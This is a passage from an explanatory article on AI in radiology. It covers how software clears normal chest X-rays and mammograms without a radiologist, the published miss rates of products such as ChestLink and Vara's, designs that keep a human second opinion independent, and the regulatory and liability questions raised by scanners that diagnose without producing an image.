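If the 100 cancers are spread among 10,000 people and the machine clears 90% of the healthy people, both radiologists have to look at 8,915 scans. The independent reader finds about three of the missed cancers, and the other finds one. A hospital that pays for the second arrangement may believe it has full protection when it has a third of what the independent reader provides.

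The real difference could be smaller. The strongest experimental evidence concerns false alarms. The PRAIM comparison comes closest to a measurement for false all-clears, and it suggests a factor of about two at most. The 60% may also be too high, since a cancer that a machine misses is often hard for a person to see too.

### Signing off a probability

The radiologists in all these studies could look at the scan and disagree with the machine, but a radiologist who receives only "probability of haemorrhage: 3%" from an image-free system has no image to check. In the example of the five missed cancers, a radiologist who signs every such result leaves all five undetected, the same number as with no radiologist.

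The radiologist still knows the patient's history, which improved accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists might find that history easier to combine with an image-free result than with an ordinary AI prediction. The history overlaps less with what the network has measured, so treating the two as independent would be less of a mistake.

But the patient's history may contain no sign of what the network has missed, as with the woman's brain tumour in the previous section. In that case, the radiologist's signature records who is responsible for the result but does not make it safer.

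Radiologists would also struggle to learn when to distrust such a system. Someone who reads images alongside an AI can notice, for example, that it often mistakes a normal variation for disease. Without images, radiologists could learn about its errors only from full scans and from patients who return with a missed illness. Some might react by trusting the network too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A radiologist who overrides a probability without any evidence about the scan is as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one.

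### Keeping the second opinion independent

Hospitals can arrange the work so that the human opinion doesn't depend on the machine's. The table compares three such designs with simple sign-off.

| Design | When the radiologist learns the machine's answer | Who looks at scans the machine clears | Images an image-free system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Before deciding | A radiologist, with the answer in view | None, but then there is nothing to look at |
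| Reading first | After giving a verdict | A radiologist | One for every patient |
| Double reading | After both have decided | A radiologist | One for every patient |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Not at all, if the software hides it | Nobody | Only for the uncertain cases |

With PRAIM's safety net, the radiologist **reads first** and records a verdict before any alert appears, so the alert can add a suspicion but can't lead the reader to drop one. The reader may still reject a correct alert. Reading first also saves no reading time, which is one reason a hospital might prefer to show the machine's answer first.

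**Double reading** treats the machine as one of two readers. Eisemann and colleagues describe a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more breast cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a simulation on mammograms from the British National Health Service, replacing the second reader with AI would cut reading time by 32% and increase detection by 17.7%. The researchers also ran the software at 12 sites without letting it influence care, and the new data differed enough that the software's threshold needed recalibration. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) kept both human readers and added AI as a third, which sent more cases for review and found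 additional cancers.

Double reading needs a rule for settling disagreements, and its benefit can be lost at that step. If the radiologist suspects cancer and the machine doesn't flag it, whoever settles the case may accept the machine's result for the same reasons an individual reader would.

**Referral of uncertain cases** means that the machine decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, for one chest abnormality, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases if missing the abnormality is harmful enough, and in most of those should not see the AI's prediction. This is because the radiologists were good at the cases that were difficult for the AI but poor at combining its predictions with their own judgement.

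This design is the only one of the three that suits image-free diagnosis, since the other two need an image of every patient. Suppose that in the earlier example, two of the machine's five missed cancers are among the cases it marks as uncertain. Those two patients get a full scan, and a radiologist who finds 60% of such cancers catches 1.2 of them on average. That is slightly more than the reader caught by checking all 8,915 all-clears after seeing "normal", and it takes far less reading. The other three patients go home with a confident all-clear, and radiologists have no image to check it against.

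## Machines that report without a radiologist

Companies already sell software that can issue final reports on scans without a radiologist. These products analyze ordinary images, and the ones for chest X-rays and mammograms report only on scans that look normal. Their record is the best available guide to what happens when a hospital stops having a radiologist read scans, and to how regulators might treat a system that also diagnoses from raw data without an image.

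### How a machine clears a normal scan

Autonomous reading of normal scans has four steps:

1. The software scores the image for each abnormality it can recognise.
2. It compares the scores with a threshold.
3. If every score is below the threshold, the software writes a normal report and nobody reads the image.
4. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the image in the usual way.

ChestLink, a chest X-ray product from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks for 75 abnormalities, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. One false alarm is enough to send an image to a radiologist, so checking for this many abnormalities makes healthy people hard to clear. If each check raised a false alarm in 1% of healthy people, independently of the others, only 47% of healthy people (0.99⁷⁵) would get an automatic report.

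The threshold for clearing an X-ray determines how much work the software saves and how much disease it misses. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024) describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients that used the highest of 85 scores as the overall score. With a threshold strict enough to catch 99.9% of the X-rays with notable findings, the software cleared 24.5% of the 730 unremarkable ones. When the threshold was loosened to catch 98%, it cleared 52.7%. The looser threshold cleared about 206 more unremarkable X-rays but missed about 23 more with notable findings.

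Under this arrangement, a radiologist reviews every positive diagnosis the machine suggests. A false alarm therefore takes up some of the radiologist's time, but if the machine misses an abnormality, its report goes out without a radiologist checking it.

### ChestLink's published misses

ChestLink was the first product with a European certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, has owned it since completing its purchase of Oxipit, its developer, in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026).

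*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ChestLink on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care in the Finnish city of Oulu. ChestLink cleared 1,701 of them, including 156 in which the radiologist's original report had described an abnormality. Two radiologists looked at the 156 again and dismissed 147 of the findings, including healed rib fractures, as insignificant or mistaken. The other nine were four slightly enlarged hearts, four cases of slightly increased opacity in the lungs and one small collection of fluid beside a lung.

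Those nine misses are 0.09% of all the X-rays, 0.18% of the abnormal ones and 0.53% of those ChestLink cleared. The last figure matters most to a patient who receives an automatic report, because it is the chance that the report is wrong.

Other studies allow the same calculation. For *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool at four Danish hospitals, where 72% of the patients had an abnormality. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) identifies the tool as ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a conference paper that compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports in the UK. For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product, Annalise, at five British hospital sites for a year without letting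 its answers affect care.

| Study | X-rays | Cleared by software | Misses | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 9,579 | 1,701 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 1,529 | 130 | 10 | 77 |
| AuntMinnie | 82,761 | 9,821 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Storey and colleagues (Annalise) | 63,083 | 12,422 | 31 | 2.5 |

The Danish rate is much higher partly because Plesner and colleagues counted every abnormality, while the other rows include only those that reviewers considered significant. Only one of the ten Danish misses was critical. The rate also depends on how many of the patients' X-rays are abnormal. If 10% were abnormal and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the Danish rate would fall from 77 to about 4 per 1,000. A hospital therefore can't assume that a miss rate from primary care will apply to its wards.

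The Finnish figures also depend on radiologists being right. If ChestLink and the original report both called an X-ray normal, the study counted it as correctly cleared, and no CT scan or follow-up could change that. The two radiologists who settled disagreements could infer ChestLink's answer because it had cleared every X-ray they reviewed. One member of the group worked for Oxipit.

Software can have a low miss rate among the scans it clears and still be poor at detecting abnormal ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, one of which covered about a million X-rays in India. By the review's figures, the software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays (1,011 of 3,033). But it cleared so many healthy people that it made only one miss per 1,000 clearances, fewer than in Oulu.

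Vasilev and colleagues conclude that autonomous systems are ready for clinical practice, although only two of the 11 studies were prospective. They emphasize their own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, where software cleared 54.8% with 290 misses. Their review lists the software's specificity as 100%, which would mean that all 260,058 X-rays it didn't clear were abnormal. That is 45% of the people examined, whereas the usual share given in the review is 1% to 20%. The specificity isn't credible, and the mistake may have arisen because the reviewers reconstructed most of their counts from published percentages.

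### Vara's certificate for breast screening

On 2 September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software was used in the PRAIM study, announced a European certificate for "autonomous triage" of mammograms (Vara, 2026). The software can report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, and that Vara hasn't named the body that assessed the product. AuntMinnieEurope describes an earlier certificate for using Vara's software as an independent second reader.

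Vara presents PRAIM as an important part of its evidence, but two radiologists read every mammogram in that study. In *Radiologists and AI*, Ridley describes a study closer to the certified use. Vara and two hospitals had the software report the likely normal cases among nearly 1.2 million German mammograms and refer the rest. The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on an automatic report.

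PRAIM still allows a rough estimate of how many cancers autonomous triage would miss. If nobody had read the mammograms that its software rated as normal, screening would have missed about 7 to 13 cancers per 100,000 women screened, or 1% to 2% of the cancers the programme found. The estimate leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed, and the certified product may use a different threshold.

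In the same study, however, the software's alerts led to about 78 cancer diagnoses per 100,000 women. A programme that kept the alerts but stopped reading the normal group might therefore find more cancers than one without AI.

However, it would save less work than one might expect. The software rated 57% of mammograms as normal, but these take up only about 40% of reading time because PRAIM's radiologists already read them about twice as fast as untagged ones.

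Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot.

Monitoring a site's results should catch large changes, such as a new mammography machine that makes the software less accurate, but small losses would be hard to notice. At the detection rate in the PRAIM study, a site that screens 20,000 women a year finds about 134 cancers, and that number varies by about 12 in either direction by chance. If automatic reports missed 2% of the cancers, it would fall by only about three. Finding such a loss would take a random audit of cleared mammograms or years of follow-up.

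Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately. The certificate lets the company sell the product across Europe, but national guidelines determine whether a programme can use it this way.

### The precedent in eye screening

Autonomous diagnosis reached patients earlier in eye care. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which The Next Web describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Primary care clinics can use it without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

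IDx-DR resembles the image-free proposals more closely than ChestLink does. It answers one closed question and gives positive as well as negative results. It also allows testing where no specialist works, and patients who test positive are referred to a specialist.

In autonomous eye screening, a specialist can still open the photograph if a result seems wrong. Diabetic eye disease also usually develops slowly, and doctors screen people with diabetes repeatedly, so a later test can catch what an earlier one missed. A patient with a brain haemorrhage may not get a second test in time. The success of autonomous eye screening is therefore weak evidence for relying on an image-free head scan in an emergency.

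### Reasons to remove the reader

The most practical reason to let machines report without a radiologist is a shortage of radiologists. Oxipit, citing the Royal College of Radiologists' 2023 census, puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at over 30% and says it could reach 40% by 2027. Radiologists' workload grew by more than 30% in five years. Waiting days for a scan to be read can harm the patient even when the report is perfect.

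Automatic reports could be ready before a patient leaves the department. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spends three to four minutes reading each one. In its tests, ChestLink cleared 15% to 20% of X-rays. If nobody checked those, the hospital would save 36 to 80 minutes of reading a day, which is useful but wouldn't replace a radiologist.

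How much reporting work software could remove depends on how many scans are normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs*, by Schalekamp and colleagues, found that software could identify half of the normal X-rays in Dutch hospitals. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the study estimates a 15% reduction in reporting work. The potential reduction is larger in breast screening, because about 97% of mammograms are normal and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one.

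In a clinic with no radiologist, a machine can be useful without being as good as one. Suppose such a clinic sees 100 people with a treatable disease, and the machine finds 80 of them. A good radiologist might have found 90, but without the machine the clinic would have found only those whose symptoms made the disease obvious. The benefit depends on whether treatment is available and whether the clinic can confirm positive results, since most positive results for a rare disease would be false alarms.

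There is also evidence that a radiologist can make the result worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, a typical radiologist was less accurate than the AI alone, even after seeing its predictions. Patients gain nothing from a second opinion if the radiologist accepts the AI's errors and overrules its correct findings.

In the Danish results, ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%. But ChestLink also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays. Sensitivity alone is a poor way to judge which reader is better, because software that flagged every X-ray would score 100%.

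The later Danish study made a fairer comparison by setting the software's threshold so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, 158 each. The software's misses were more serious on average. Louis Plesner, who led both studies, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can report alone. At sensitivities of 98% and above, the software had fewer critical misses than the reports.

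### New York's public hospitals and Hinton's forecast

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI". He said that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers, and that replacing radiologists would save a lot of money but require a change in regulation.

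PRAIM gives him some support, since its software caught many cancers that radiologists had missed. But both PRAIM and MASAI kept radiologists in the programme, so neither shows that AI would do as well alone. Normal mammograms are also an unusually favourable case for AI. A radiologist who reads head scans has to consider many diseases and incidental findings.

Radiologists have raised objections that better accuracy wouldn't fully answer, such as Plesner's concern about clinical context. Radiologists at Leiden were also sceptical at first, questioning how much autonomy the software should have and who would be liable for its mistakes. Willem Grootjans, who heads the hospital's imaging services, supports autonomous AI as a way to "stop doing tasks we no longer need to do". He is arguing for handing over routine work, which is a smaller change than replacing a large share of the staff.

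Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but Semafor reports that their number in the United States has grown since then. It suggests that AI increased demand for radiologists by making them more productive, though growing numbers of scans could also explain the increase. Regulators have, however, since certified products that take over part of radiologists' work.

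### What the law requires

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation for a particular use, so clearance to assist a radiologist doesn't cover reporting without one. For most devices, the manufacturer obtains clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IDx-DR had no equivalent, so its manufacturer used the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In November 2026, Sectra said only that it was planning to seek FDA clearance for selected AI applications.

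In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, so FDA authorisation alone wouldn't allow a hospital to leave even the normal ones to software.

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess higher-risk medical devices. ChestLink and Vara's software are both certified as Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Certification allows a company to sell a product for its stated purpose, but other rules may still require a doctor to check the result. Leiden uses ChestLink without letting it report autonomously. According to Oxipit, Dutch medical law and the EU AI Act currently require a physician to validate a diagnosis before anyone passes it on.

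The AI Act probably isn't stopping Leiden at present. It classes AI in such medical devices as high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 may not require a doctor to approve every report. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it also requires two people to confirm each match, but it has no such rule for medical scans. That leaves room for Vara's argument that continuous monitoring of a site counts as human oversight, although regulators and courts haven't yet tested it.

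### Who is liable for a miss

When a radiologist signs a report, a patient harmed by a mistake in it can make a claim against the radiologist or the hospital. With an automatic report, the hospital may still be at fault for using the software on unsuitable patients or ignoring a monitoring warning. ChestLink, for example, can issue a normal report only for adults who were X-rayed standing up, with the beam entering from behind. The doctor who ordered the scan may also be at fault for accepting an all-clear that didn't fit the patient's symptoms.

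The manufacturer can also be liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove one.

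A missed cancer doesn't by itself prove that the software is defective. Software with a correctly stated sensitivity of 99% will miss, on average, one diseased patient in 100 even when it works as described. To prove a defect, the patient would need to show that the software performed worse than people were entitled to expect. If it produced no image, experts would have no picture to help them judge that.

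Leiden is preparing for these disputes by developing procedures for overriding the software, recording its decisions and insuring against its errors. The hospital is working with lawyers and regulators because responsibility is shared and the rules are not yet settled.

### Assessing a device that leaves no image

No regulator appears to have authorised an MRI or CT system that diagnoses without making an image. Philips's European patent protects its invention but doesn't permit anyone to use it on patients. ChestLink, Vara and IDx-DR aren't direct precedents, because all three read images that a person can open.

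But regulators do approve laboratory tests that produce only a number or a yes-or-no answer. They could assess an image-free scanner similarly, by comparing its answers with reliable diagnoses from another source, at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

The approved use would have to be narrow. If a network checks only for haemorrhage, a regulator could require it to report "no haemorrhage found" instead of "normal", and could require an ordinary scan whenever the symptoms remain unexplained.

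Errors would be harder to investigate after approval with an image-free system. Keski-Filppula and colleagues settled 156 disagreements by looking at old X-rays, and concluded that ChestLink had been right in 147. Without those images, they would have had to call 156 patients back for a scan, and some of the findings would have changed or healed by then. A manufacturer would therefore need to arrange confirmatory scans and random audits from the start.

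The regulator would also have to decide what happens when monitoring detects a fault. ATMON can return a breast screening site to full reading by radiologists because the site has mammograms for them to read. A clinic whose only scanner makes no images would have to stop testing or send every patient to a hospital with an ordinary scanner.
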